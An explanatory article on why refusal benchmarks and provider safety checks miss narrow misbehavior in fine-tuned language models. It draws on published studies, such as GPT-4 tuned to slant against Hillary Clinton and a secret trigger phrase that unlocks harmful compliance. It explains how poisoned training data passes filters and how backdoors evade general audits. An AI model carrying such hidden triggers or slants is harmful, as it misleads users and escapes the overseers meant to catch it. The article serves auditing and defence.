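# Why narrow misbehavior escapes general safety checks on fine-tuned models

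## Fine-tuned models, safety checks and narrow misbehavior

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model on a smaller, tailored set of examples to give it a particular style, format or skill. A bank might fine-tune a general chat model on past conversations with its customers, and a software company might fine-tune one on its own code. The model before this extra training is called the base model. It has normally had safety training, so it refuses, for example, to explain how to build a bomb or to write threats. Fine-tuning can weaken that safety training, or leave it intact and add a harmful behavior.

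Most customers who fine-tune a large AI company's model use hosted fine-tuning. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains the model and runs it on its own servers without releasing the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. By January 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (2024), OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon all offered such a service or had announced one. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, describes the usual procedure. The customer prepares a file of at least ten examples, each a prompt with the desired answer, uploads it and picks a base model. OpenAI updates the weights so that the model produces outputs like those in the file, and the customer sends requests to the result much as to any other OpenAI model. The company says it sees improvements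 with 50 to 100 examples, so a short file can change a model noticeably.

OpenAI is closing this service in stages. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting jobs from organizations that had never fine-tuned a model, and on 6 January 2027 it will stop accepting new jobs from the remaining customers. Existing fine-tuned models will remain available until OpenAI retires their base models.

### Where a provider can check

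A provider can screen the uploaded training data, test the finished model before anyone uses it, and monitor requests and answers once the model is in service. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) lists all three among existing defenses. For example, Microsoft screens the data and then tests the model on its Azure platform, while OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes live monitoring that can hold back an answer during further checks.

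Each check has a weakness. A data filter that reads examples one at a time will pass a file whose examples look innocent individually but form a harmful pattern together. Live monitoring covers every real request, which no advance test can do, but it starts only once people are using the model. Safety therefore depends heavily on the test between these two stages, especially because providers seldom repair a model after a customer has changed it. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* that repeating the safety training for every customer's job takes too much computation and may also undo some of the customization.

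### Who gets hurt

In *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*, Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023) tried to abuse OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-4 to find its weaknesses, and they divided the abuses by who talks to the finished model. A customer may remove the model's refusals and then make harmful requests himself. The victims are then third parties, such as people whose private email addresses he extracts or people harmed by the instructions he obtains. A customer may also alter a model and offer it to other people who don't know it has been tampered with. Those users are then the targets, and may read invented scandals about a politician or copy code that contains a malicious web address.

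Customers can upload harmful training data without meaning to. Pelrine and colleagues note that a company that trains on its own users' conversations may pick up examples that an outsider planted there. Huang and colleagues consider unintentional uploads of harmful data more common than deliberate ones. In their experiments, harmful examples mixed into the training file barely affected the model's accuracy on the customer's own task, so an honest customer who checks only that the product works would probably not notice a problem. They also describe a case in which someone uploads harmful data to get the provider into legal trouble, since the harmful answers come from the provider's servers.

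If a customer has removed a model's refusals, the model will answer openly harmful requests, and sending it a list of such requests is a sensible way to find that out. A list like this, scored by how often the model complies, is a refusal benchmark. It is the most common form of general safety check, a fixed test over broad categories of harm that nobody designed for the particular model being tested. The users of a tampered product, by contrast, ask about mayors, pensions and Python, and nothing on the list resembles their questions.

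### Narrow misbehavior

Narrow misbehavior is harmful conduct that appears only under certain circumstances, such as a particular person, topic, code pattern or situation, while the model otherwise behaves normally. These circumstances are called the activation condition. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) studies a model that secretly favors one politician and defines this misbehavior more formally as a measurable increase in the probability of certain outputs, relative to the base model, only when the activation condition is present.

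Three hypothetical fine-tuned models illustrate the problem. A town's news chatbot answers questions about local affairs correctly, but whenever someone asks about the mayor, it mentions a fraud inquiry that never took place. A bank's assistant gives sound advice on mortgages and savings but steers everyone who asks about pensions toward one expensive fund. A programming assistant writes good code, except that when a program has to store passwords, it uses a method that attackers broke years ago. All three refuse to give bomb-making instructions, just as their base models would.

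"Narrow" describes the condition that triggers the misbehavior, not how many people the harm reaches. Questions about one small-town mayor are very rare among everything people ask chatbots, but they might be one in fifty on the town's own news site. If the site's model answers 1,000 questions a day and lies in 70% of its answers about the mayor, it tells 14 lies about her a day.

### The coverage calculation

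Why a general check overlooks such a model is largely a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a tester draws prompts at random from some large pool, and a share $q$ of that pool meets the activation condition. When the condition holds, the model misbehaves with probability $p$. A single prompt then exposes the misbehavior with probability $qp$ and fails to do so with probability $1 - qp$. If the draws are independent, all $n$ of them fail with probability $(1 - qp)^n$, and the chance of at least one hit is

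$$1 - (1 - qp)^n.$$

This is a special case of what *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls aggregate risk, where each query has its own probability of drawing out the bad behavior.

A plausible value for $n$ is 330, the length of HEx-PHI, a benchmark of harmful requests that Egler and colleagues gave to their auditor as a tool. A plausible value for $p$ is 0.7, roughly the rate at which Lamerton and Roger's models misbehaved in conversations that met the condition. The value of $q$ is assumed to be one prompt in 10,000. The product $qp$ is then 0.00007, the expected number of hits is $330 \times 0.00007$, or about 0.023, and the chance of at least one hit is about 2.3%. If the model misbehaved every time its condition held, the chance would rise only to 3.2%. The chance is low mainly because the condition is rare, and a tester can compensate only by running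 more prompts, about 42,800 for a 95% chance of at least one hit.

Chance of at least one hit, with $p = 0.7$:

| Share of prompts meeting the condition | 330 prompts | 3,300 prompts | 33,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20.6% | 90.1% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.3% | 20.6% | 90.1% |
| none | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Even these figures overstate how well the test works, because one hit is rarely enough to fail a model. OpenAI blocks a fine-tuned model only when too many answers in a category of harm fail, and the chance of two or more hits in the worked example is about 0.03%. A single hit is also hard to distinguish from the occasional harmful answers that ordinary models give. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi et al., 2023) found that GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 1.8% of the benchmark before any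 fine-tuning. That is about six answers on a list of 330, so a seventh would not stand out.

Jones and colleagues note that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, whereas deployed models process billions a day. Even if relevant requests were no more common in deployment than in the test pool, the invented model would meet its condition about 100 times in a million requests and misbehave about 70 times.

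### When the list contains no relevant prompt

So far the prompts have been drawn at random from a pool that contains at least some relevant ones. A real refusal benchmark is a fixed list of prompts, written once and reused for every model. If no prompt on the list mentions the mayor, $q$ is zero and the formula gives $1 - 1^n = 0$. Adding more prompts that don't mention the mayor doesn't change this result.

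Running the list again does not help either if none of its prompts can set off the misbehavior. Let $p_i$ be the probability that prompt $i$ sets it off. Then $r$ passes through the list find the misbehavior with probability $1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i)^r$, which is zero for any $r$ when every $p_i$ is zero. Repetition helps when the $p_i$ are small but positive. Jones and colleagues found many such prompts, including attempts to defeat a model's safeguards that nearly always failed but sometimes worked after enough tries.

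The condition that triggers misbehavior can be a phrase rather than a subject. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse ordinary harmful requests but comply when they included a secret phrase. On the plain benchmark, the model gave harmful answers 4.2% of the time, not far above the original model's 1.8%. With the phrase added to the same requests, the rate was 63.3%. The plain benchmark missed most of the misbehavior because its requests lacked the phrase, an argument that doesn't depend on GPT-3.5 being an old model.

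Testers could search for bad behavior instead of sampling blindly. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, do this for very long and very repetitive answers. Their method starts from random prompts, keeps the ones with the worst answers, generates variations on those, and repeats. It then multiplies the probabilities of the successive steps to estimate the overall rate, and it reaches severe cases with as few as 200 evaluations. But length and repetition come in degrees, so the search can move from prompts that produce rather long answers to prompts that produce very long ones. If a chatbot is truthful about everyone except the mayor, the search probably has no such intermediate answers to follow, since the chatbot's answers about the deputy mayor are correct. The forecasts of Jones and colleagues have a similar problem. They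 extrapolate from the ten test queries most likely to produce the behavior, and assume that test and deployment queries come from the same source. If none of the test queries meets the condition that triggers the behavior, the test results provide no basis for the extrapolation.

Eshra and colleagues also stress that such a rate depends on both the model and the pool of prompts. The news chatbot lies much more often when answering people in that town than when answering the general public, so no single figure describes how often it lies.

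### When the answer passes the scorer

A check can also elicit a harmful answer and still pass the model, because the scorer can mark that answer as harmless. The scorer may be a person but is more often another language model. If it marks a share $s$ of the bad answers as bad, the chance of recording at least one is $1 - (1 - qps)^n$, which is zero if either $q$ or $s$ is zero.

The mayor's invented fraud inquiry would appear in a polite paragraph with no threats, slurs or instructions for a crime. A judge told to look for violence, hate and illicit advice would not flag it, or ten thousand paragraphs like it, and would very likely miss the pension advice and the weak password code too. Adding prompts will not fix this, because the tester needs a different rule for what counts as bad. A list without relevant prompts does need different prompts, so someone who confuses the two failures will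 spend money on the wrong fix.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same division. At OpenAI, they took real conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next reply, and graded the replies. They argue that because these conversations resemble those the new model will receive, coverage is largely a matter of having a large enough sample and graders sensitive enough to find the misbehavior in it. Their threshold for detecting a new misbehavior was about 0.003% of traffic. The rate in the worked example, 0.007%, is above that, so a large enough replay could in principle catch the invented model's misbehavior if the graders recognized it. But the method needs past conversations of the right kind. A provider has many of these for its own general chatbot and may have none for a product that a customer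 is about to launch.

Researchers have proposed three remedies. In topic-specific probing, the tester asks the model many questions about one suspected subject and scores the answers for slant or harm. This brings $q$ close to 1 if the suspicion is correct and the subject alone is enough to trigger the misbehavior. Behavioral diffing compares the fine-tuned model's answers with its base model's answers to the same prompts and looks for systematic differences, so the tester doesn't have to decide in advance what a bad answer looks like. Input-output comparison checks a single answer for content that the request neither supplied nor called for, such as an unexplained web address.

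## What providers' checks and refusal benchmarks measure

OpenAI tests each fine-tuned model when training finishes and decides from the result whether the customer may use it. The test covers 13 categories of harm. Eight deal with violence, threats, hate, self-harm and sexual content. The other five are "illicit" (advice on committing illegal acts, such as how to shoplift), "advice", "propaganda", "sensitive" and "highly-sensitive". OpenAI's definitions of the last four refer to its own policies. It defines propaganda, for example, as praise or assistance for an ideology "that violates our policies".

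OpenAI sets a pass threshold for each category in advance. If a model fails, the customer gets a message naming the categories that fell short and can look up the results in the job's record. OpenAI suggests using these results to decide what to improve before retraining. Its guide does not include the test questions or the thresholds, so a customer whose model passes learns only that it gave few enough bad answers, by OpenAI's count, in each of the 13 categories.

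Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two checks on fine-tuning jobs for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 on Azure. Before training, Microsoft screens the customer's data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm, and the job fails if any of these exceeds a set severity. After training, Microsoft simulates a conversation with the new model, looks for the same four kinds of content, and refuses to deploy the model if it produces them too often. Microsoft tells the customer which categories caused a failure, but the customer cannot change the thresholds.

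Microsoft's safety evaluations generally use one copy of GPT-4o, fine-tuned for the purpose, to attack the system under test with hostile prompts, and another copy to label the risk of each answer as very low, low, medium or high. Microsoft's *Evaluate model performance* defines the resulting score, the defect rate, as the share of answers above a severity threshold, typically medium.

### Which services still take new jobs

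OpenAI's check now applies to a shrinking group of customers. On 2 July 2026 OpenAI stopped taking fine-tuning jobs from organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. On 14 January 2027 it will shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, two of the three models its guide lists for supervised fine-tuning, along with their fine-tuned versions. The remaining customers therefore have little reason to wait for the final deadline of 6 January, since a version of either model trained in the first days of January would run for less than two weeks.

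Microsoft is moving more slowly. Under its retirement schedule as of June 2026, Microsoft will retire the base versions of the six OpenAI models that can be fine-tuned on Azure by mid-October 2026, and close them to new fine-tuning customers at that point. Existing customers can continue training until at least April 2027 and use their fine-tuned models until October of that year. After OpenAI's announcement in May, businesses could still fine-tune Google's Gemini through Google's cloud and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's, according to Tessl, a company that sells tools for reviewing AI-written code.

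### Harms with and without a category

A model with a narrow misbehavior can fail one of these tests only if its answers fit one of the test's categories, as some would. If a model insulted one ethnic group and treated everyone else politely, its insults would count as hate under both lists. OpenAI's two sensitive categories might cover answers that gave out one person's private records.

Propaganda seems the closest category to political slant, but its definition is narrow. It would cover a model that praised a violent extremist movement whenever someone asked about the movement's history, but probably not one that favored an ordinary politician, since OpenAI presumably doesn't forbid support for legal parties. OpenAI's list doesn't cover invented scandals either. It includes only threatening harassment, which involves violence or serious harm toward the target, and a false report of a fraud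 inquiry contains no such threat.

The table applies the two lists to some hypothetical cases, going by the published definitions.

| Narrow misbehavior | OpenAI's 13 categories | Microsoft's four categories |
|---|---|---|
| Insults one ethnic group | Hate | Hate and unfairness |
| Encourages self-harm when users mention dieting | Self-harm | Self-harm |
| Praises one extremist movement | Propaganda | None, unless the answer is also hateful or violent |
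| Reveals one person's private data | Sensitive or highly-sensitive | None |
| Steers pension savers to an expensive fund | Advice, if it breaks OpenAI's policies | None |
| Invents a scandal about a mayor | None | None |
| Favors one mainstream politician | None | None |
| Writes insecure code for storing passwords | None | None |

Even when a check has a category for a harm, it catches the harm only if enough prompts elicit it. Suppose OpenAI sent 100 prompts on propaganda and tolerated five bad answers (both numbers are invented). A model that praised a single movement would fail only if at least six prompts elicited that praise, and a list meant to cover many ideologies would rarely include six prompts about one of them. Microsoft generates its prompts automatically, which could add variety, but they are still designed to elicit four kinds of content and are unlikely to be about local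 government.

### How a refusal benchmark works

Researchers outside the companies usually test fine-tuned models with published refusal benchmarks, whose makers write or collect the requests and often sort them by type of harm. AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues released in 2023, has 520 requests. HEx-PHI has 330 in 11 categories, including illegal activity, physical harm and malware. As Egler and colleagues note, its prompts come partly from AdvBench and partly from Anthropic's records of people trying to provoke bad answers, so a model that does well on one could be expected to do well on the other.

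There are two common ways to decide whether a model has complied with a request. One is to search the answer for stock refusals such as "I can't help with that". The other is to have a second language model judge whether the answer is harmful.

Sometimes a model neither refuses nor helps. Asked for a phishing email, it may explain why phishing is illegal and how to report it. A phrase search would count this answer as compliance because it contains no refusal phrase, while a judge would probably call it safe. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), Lee, Lee and colleagues applied both methods to 91,090 answers to harmful requests, and the methods disagreed on 9,653, or nearly 11%. In 92% of the disagreements, the answer contained no refusal phrase, but Llama Guard, a model Meta trained to recognize unsafe content, rated it safe.

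A refusal score is also hard to interpret without the base model's score. Lee and colleagues excluded one version of the open model Mistral 7B from their study because it refused only 16% to 18% of AdvBench requests before any tampering. A fine-tuned version that complied with 80% of the requests would look alarming, even though fine-tuning had not made it more compliant. A company that tests only its own models can set thresholds based on their scores before fine-tuning.

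Some benchmarks also include harmless questions, such as the 250 safe prompts in XSTest that resemble unsafe ones. XSTest uses these prompts to find models that refuse too readily and doesn't check whether the answers are true.

### When harmless training changes the score

A safety score can also change for reasons unrelated to safety. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Meta's Llama and two of Alibaba's Qwen, all small open models, on harmless data, much as an ordinary customer might. Four of the five training sets had answers the researchers could check to see whether the training had worked. These sets contained school math problems (GSM8k), science questions with written reasoning (Science10k), multiple-choice science questions (ARC) and true-or-false questions about a passage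 (BoolQ).

The researchers then tested each model on 1,840 harmful prompts from four published sets and had Llama Guard rate the answers. They repeated the test after each of five passes through the training data. The table shows the share of answers rated harmful for the version of each model that did best at its task, since a customer would most likely keep that one.

| Training data | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
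|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9.4% | 5.1% | 27.0% | 6.8% |
| GSM8k | 11.2% | 6.9% | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| Science10k | 10.8% | 3.6% | 14.2% | 5.7% |
| ARC | 10.7% | 6.5% | 48.7% | 35.8% |
| BoolQ | 17.1% | 7.8% | 5.2% | 7.1% |

After training on multiple-choice questions, the smaller Qwen model appeared to give harmful answers about half the time, and the larger one more than a third of the time. When the researchers read some of the answers, they found that models that had learned to answer science questions with a single letter were also answering dangerous requests that way, and that Llama Guard had rated many of these replies unsafe. These were false alarms, because a bare "C" doesn't help anyone commit a crime. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suspect that Llama Guard was unreliable here because the exchanges were so unlike the ones it was trained on.

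Even a correct rating would not have been enough. An open-ended benchmark reveals little about how a model that answers in letters will behave on the multiple-choice questions its customer will send. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest rewriting benchmark requests in the format of the customer's task. They cite Chen and colleagues (2026), who found that models often fail to refuse a harmful request when it comes as a multiple-choice question. They also recommend reporting perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model, next to every safety score. High perplexity may mean the answers are gibberish. They measured it with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, so adding it to a provider's automatic check would take very little compute.

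Even when the answers made sense, the safety result depended on which requests were used. After training on GSM8k, Llama 8B was safer than the original model on SORRY-Bench, a list of 440 requests, but less safe on 500 requests from a collection called BeaverTails, with the same judge in both tests. Changing the judge could matter just as much. As Llama 1B was trained on general instructions, the share of harmful answers often fell, while a judge that looked only for compliance scored the model as complying with more requests.

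Harmfulness also varied with the length of training. It generally rose during the first two passes through the data and fell in later ones, and the researchers could not explain why. The models were small and tested only in English, and larger commercial models may not lose their fluency so easily.

Across the four harmless tasks, Llama 8B's score ranged from 3.6% to 7.8%, or about 12 to 26 harmful answers to 330 requests. Variation this large could easily hide a narrow misbehavior.

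OpenAI advises customers to run their own evaluations, since its 13 categories cannot show whether a model is suitable for a particular use. Its guide recommends holding back part of the training data and checking whether the fine-tuned model does better on it than the base model. This is a good test of whether the training worked, but the held-back examples have the same faults as the rest of the file. If an outsider had planted lies about the mayor in the file used to train the town news site's chatbot, the held-back part would probably contain some of the same lies, and the chatbot would score well for repeating them. Similarly, a model trained to recognize malicious commands could score well on held-back commands but miss the same commands written another way.

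### What general checks do catch

A provider still has good reason to run a general check on every job, because removing a model's refusals is easy and cheap. Stanford HAI reports that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples, for less than 20 cents, broke its guardrails. The model then complied with a wide range of harmful requests, including requests for malware and hate speech.

Benchmarks easily detect this kind of damage. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned six open models on 100 harmful examples each. Before the training, each model refused at least 91% of AdvBench requests; afterwards, none refused more than 6%. Llama Guard rated at most 9% of the original models' answers unsafe, compared with 84% to 98% of the altered models' answers. On either measure, any reasonable threshold would separate the original models from the altered ones.

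The check also takes little enough work to run on every job. A list of 330 requests needs 330 answers and 330 ratings, and no employee has to read the customer's data or guess what might be wrong with the model. Because the questions stay the same, the provider can compare thousands of jobs and learn how harmless models usually score. If most harmful uploads are accidents, as Huang and colleagues believe, the check also helps many honest customers by alerting them to a problem they didn't intend.

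Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, asked Microsoft for help after its data check rejected a file for violent content. Her organization was building a classifier and considered the flagged examples essential. Microsoft had already let the organization adjust the filters on its deployed models, but the training check did not use those settings.

OpenAI's customers have reported similar trouble. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a customer described training a model on requests for data analysis paired with plans for carrying them out. The model passed the safety evaluations, but when the customer later repeated the job with the same data and settings, the new model failed. Someone replied that OpenAI had since rolled out an update to prevent this. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, another customer complained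 that OpenAI had rejected a training file as unsafe without a clear explanation. These are individual complaints, so they can't be used to estimate how often harmless jobs fail.

A provider can't simply tighten its thresholds until narrow misbehavior fails too, because it would also block many harmless models. Egler and colleagues gave an auditing agent only the HEx-PHI results and tested it on models fine-tuned to evade simple checks. It caught them 19.4% of the time at a false positive rate of 1%, and 29.4% of the time at a false positive rate of 5%. Suppose a provider receives 1,000 jobs, of which ten produce models like these. At the lower false positive rate, it would catch about two of the ten and block about ten harmless models. At the higher rate, it would catch about three and block about 50.

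## A GPT-4 model turned against one politician

A tester who suspects that a model misbehaves on a particular subject can ask about it directly instead of relying on a general check. Pelrine and colleagues, mostly at the AI safety organization FAR AI, did this in 2023 with GPT-4 models they had fine-tuned to be biased against Hillary Clinton, the former US secretary of state and 2016 presidential candidate.

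Pelrine and colleagues made three training files by adding 15, 30 or 60 hostile examples to 2,269 harmless ones from an online tutorial. Each hostile example paired a question about Clinton with a partisan answer that endorsed conspiracy theories. OpenAI's filter for harmful training data let all three files through. The researchers then put the same 20 questions about Clinton to the original GPT-4 and the three fine-tuned versions, and had a newer, unaltered version of GPT-4 rate each answer as positive, neutral or negative toward her.

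| Hostile examples | Share of training file | Positive answers | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | none | 13 (65%) | 6 (30%) | 1 (5%) |
| 15 | 0.7% | 12 (60%) | 2 (10%) | 6 (30%) |
| 30 | 1.3% | 0 | 0 | 20 (100%) |
| 60 | 2.6% | 1 (5%) | 0 | 19 (95%) |

Thirty examples were enough to make every answer hostile. The figure was slightly lower with 60 examples, but the difference is a single answer and probably means nothing. With 15 examples, the model still gave 12 positive answers, only one fewer than the base model. Pelrine and colleagues point out that people could easily overlook a slant like this because most of the answers seem fine.

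The model could respond negatively about Clinton even when the question was not hostile. When asked how she compared with other secretaries of state, the version with 60 examples brought up the 2012 attack on Americans in Benghazi and her private email server, and did not compare her with anyone.

To see whether the method depended on the target, Pelrine and colleagues repeated it with Donald Trump, using 30 hostile examples. They did not score this model, but they published a sample conversation. When they asked how Trump compared with other presidents, the answer listed a tax overhaul and agreements in the Middle East as achievements, but described them as overshadowed by his disregard for the rule of law and his attacks on the press. The same model gave a favorable account of Clinton's record as secretary of state. The method evidently works on politicians of either party, though one conversation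 isn't enough to tell how often the model was hostile.

Pelrine and colleagues also checked whether the tuning had damaged the model in general. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, the version with 30 hostile examples scored 83.0% and the base model 82.2%. These scores gave no sign of a problem, but MMLU doesn't test refusals, and the paper reported no refusal benchmark for the Clinton models. In another experiment, training GPT-4 on 100 harmless answers to sensitive questions raised its rate of fully harmful answers to AdvBench requests from zero to 37.3%, so the Clinton models may also have become less likely to refuse harmful requests.

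### The model that believed in conspiracies

Pelrine and colleagues gave another GPT-4 model a broader fault by training it on arguments for 20 conspiracy theories, such as the claim that the Earth is hollow, along with a similar amount of harmless conversation. They then asked it about those 20 theories and about five that were not in its training data, including the claim that NASA faked the Moon landings, asking each question three times. The base model always answered truthfully.

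Share of truthful answers after fine-tuning:

| Type of question | Wording | 20 trained theories | 5 new theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | As in training | 7% | 7% |
| Open-ended | New | 65% | 60% |
| Yes or no | As in training | 72% | 80% |
| Yes or no | New | 95% | 87% |
| Yes or no, with explanation | Close to training | 88% | 100% |
| Yes or no, with explanation | New | 95% | 100% |

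The fault had spread to new theories, but whether it appeared depended heavily on how the question was asked. Each question format produced 15 answers, three for each of five new theories. When the question was open-ended and worded as in training, 14 of the 15 answers were false. When the model had to answer yes or no and explain itself, all 15 were true. A tester who used only the yes-or-no format would have found no problem with the model's answers about the Moon landings.

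The slant against Clinton seems to have been less sensitive to wording, since it showed up in the model's answers to 20 questions that the researchers generated separately from the training data. They did not measure whether it extended to other Democrats.

### How topic-specific probing works

The Clinton test is an early example of topic-specific probing. The tester chooses a subject, writes neutral questions about it, has a separate model score the answers, and compares the scores with the base model's. The hypothetical news chatbot that invents a fraud inquiry about the town's mayor can illustrate why each step needs some care.

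The subject here would be the mayor, perhaps because a reader has complained. Adding one or two comparable people, such as the previous mayor, would help show whether the chatbot treats everyone in local politics the same way.

The questions should be ones an ordinary reader might ask. Pelrine and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write 20 questions about Clinton. Some invited praise, such as one about how her career had been groundbreaking for women, and others raised the email controversy. Both models got the same questions, so the comparison was fair, but even a slanted model may give praise when a question invites it, so such questions may reveal little.

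Angry questions have the opposite drawback: an unaltered model may also slant its answers to them, which would make them a poor way to detect tampering. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic that ranged from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. OpenAI's models showed little or no bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions but moderate bias on charged ones. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) uses a plainer request, for the most important facts to know about a named public figure. A tester could start there and then vary the wording, since the conspiracy model's answers changed so much with the form of the question.

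A model other than the one under test should do the scoring. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. Each model then read its own description in a fresh conversation and judged, on a five-point scale, what the writer probably thought of the person. This is convenient for comparing ordinary models, but in an audit, a chatbot trained to disparage the mayor might rate a hostile paragraph about her as neutral.

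A rating of tone doesn't establish whether an answer is true, so someone has to check the facts too.

For famous people, the natural check is to compare the fine-tuned model's answers with the base model's, but the base model may have no information about a small-town mayor. Buyl and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing people with Wikipedia summaries in all six languages and checking that the models' descriptions matched those summaries. For the mayor, the tester would have to compare the answers with the town's records or newspaper archive.

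An outsider such as a journalist may not know which base model a chatbot was built from, but could make a rough comparison with other companies' models instead. This is possible because *What does AI consider praiseworthy?* (2024) found strong agreement among models about which world leaders they described favorably or unfavorably. Their scores for the same leader still varied moderately, so the comparison would reveal only a pronounced slant.

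### How many questions are enough

If a model answers negatively 30% of the time, twenty questions about one subject will almost certainly produce at least one negative answer. But the base model also gave one, so the tester has to decide whether the difference between six negative answers from the fine-tuned model and one from the base model could be luck.

Fisher's exact test assumes that the fine-tuning made no difference and that the seven negative answers fell among the 40 at random. There are 18,643,560 ways to choose seven answers out of 40, and in 1,705,440 of them one model gets at least six of the seven. The probability of a split at least this uneven is about 0.09, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the weakest Clinton model would pass, although its slant was probably real. The same test gives probabilities below one in 100 million for the other two versions.

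If a tester decided in advance to look only for increased hostility, the probability would fall to about 0.046, just under the threshold, but the test could no longer detect a model trained to flatter Clinton.

Both models got the same 20 questions, so a paired test could also compare their answers one by one, counting only the questions on which one model was negative and the other was not. In the most favorable case, five answers turned negative and none changed the other way, which gives a two-sided p-value of $2 \times (1/2)^5 = 0.0625$, still above the usual 0.05 threshold.

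Averaging the ratings makes the evidence weaker. If a positive answer counts as 1, a neutral one as 0 and a negative one as −1, as in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, the base model averages 0.60 and the version with 15 hostile examples averages 0.30. The standard error of the difference is about 0.24, so the gap of 0.30 is not statistically significant. The average hides the change here because the model still praised Clinton about as often as before but gave negative answers in place of most of its neutral ones.

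The remedy is to ask more questions. Let $p_0$ be the base model's rate of negative answers, $p_1$ the fine-tuned model's rate, and $\bar p$ the average of the two. A standard approximation for the number of questions each model must answer is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_0)^2}.$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided threshold of 0.05, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning the test would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. With rates of 5% and 30%, $n$ is about 35. Fisher's test is stricter than the approximation assumes, so it needs about 43.

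Questions per model for 80% power, when the base model answers negatively 5% of the time:

| Fine-tuned model's negative answers | Standard approximation | Fisher's exact test |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | about 140 | about 160 |
| 20% | about 75 | about 88 |
| 30% | about 35 | about 43 |
| 50% | about 14 | about 18 |

With only 20 questions, Fisher's test would detect a rise from 5% to 30% about 45% of the time. Going from 20 to 43 takes little extra work, just 46 more answers and 46 more ratings. The tester should fix the number in advance, because adding questions until the result looks significant makes false alarms more likely. The questions should also differ from one another, because asking the same one 43 times would reveal little about the model's view of Clinton beyond its answer to that question.

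The base model's rate of negative answers is uncertain, because one in 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%. If the true rate were 15%, the tester would need many more questions to show that 30% was unusual.

### Knowing whom to ask about

This assumes that the tester already suspects Clinton. A tester without a suspect could work through a list of politicians, but each added name brings another chance of a false alarm. At a threshold of 0.05, a list of 200 politicians could produce up to ten by chance. A common correction is to divide the threshold by the number of names, giving 0.00025. If the base model gave one negative answer, the fine-tuned model would then need at least 13 in 20 to stand out. The versions trained on 30 and 60 hostile examples would easily exceed that, but the one trained on 15 would fall far below it. Even a list of 200 would not include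 a small-town mayor, and searching for an unknown subject requires other methods.

Recent tests of political bias cover many subjects but include few questions on each. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with nine pairs of requests on each of 150 topics, and the topics are issues rather than people. OpenAI's test has five questions per topic. *Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a model's stance toward individuals. It measures whether models support or oppose 4,600 social media posts by about 200 politicians in 23 countries. That is roughly 23 posts per politician, about as many as the questions Pelrine and colleagues asked about Clinton. However, a model might oppose a post because of the policy in it rather than who wrote it.

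These tests are designed to measure a model's overall leaning. OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use show signs of political bias, but a slant against one rarely mentioned politician could affect even fewer answers than that.

### Slant and fair criticism

A negative answer isn't necessarily biased. The Benghazi attack and the email controversy are part of Clinton's record, and an accurate answer about either could count as negative. Readers can check some of the Trump model's criticism against polls, such as the statement that he was among the least popular presidents in modern history. Without the base model's answer to the same question, it is hard to tell how much of the criticism came from the fine-tuning.

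Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, define bias as inconsistent treatment. A model is biased if it adds caveats only when praising one side, but not if it criticizes every politician harshly. They give a model the same prompts about matched subjects, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, asking for favorable and unfavorable accounts of each. A judge compares the two answers using a list of 38 techniques, including selective caveats and uneven skepticism. Phan and colleagues stress that each technique may be defensible in a single answer and that the bias shows only across many answers.

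Their results are also a reason to keep the base model in the comparison. On a scale where 100% means no detectable difference in framing, GPT-5.5 scored 38.0%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 40.5% and Grok 4.1 Fast 47.4%. If commercial models that nobody has tampered with score this low, an uneven pair of answers is weak evidence of tampering.

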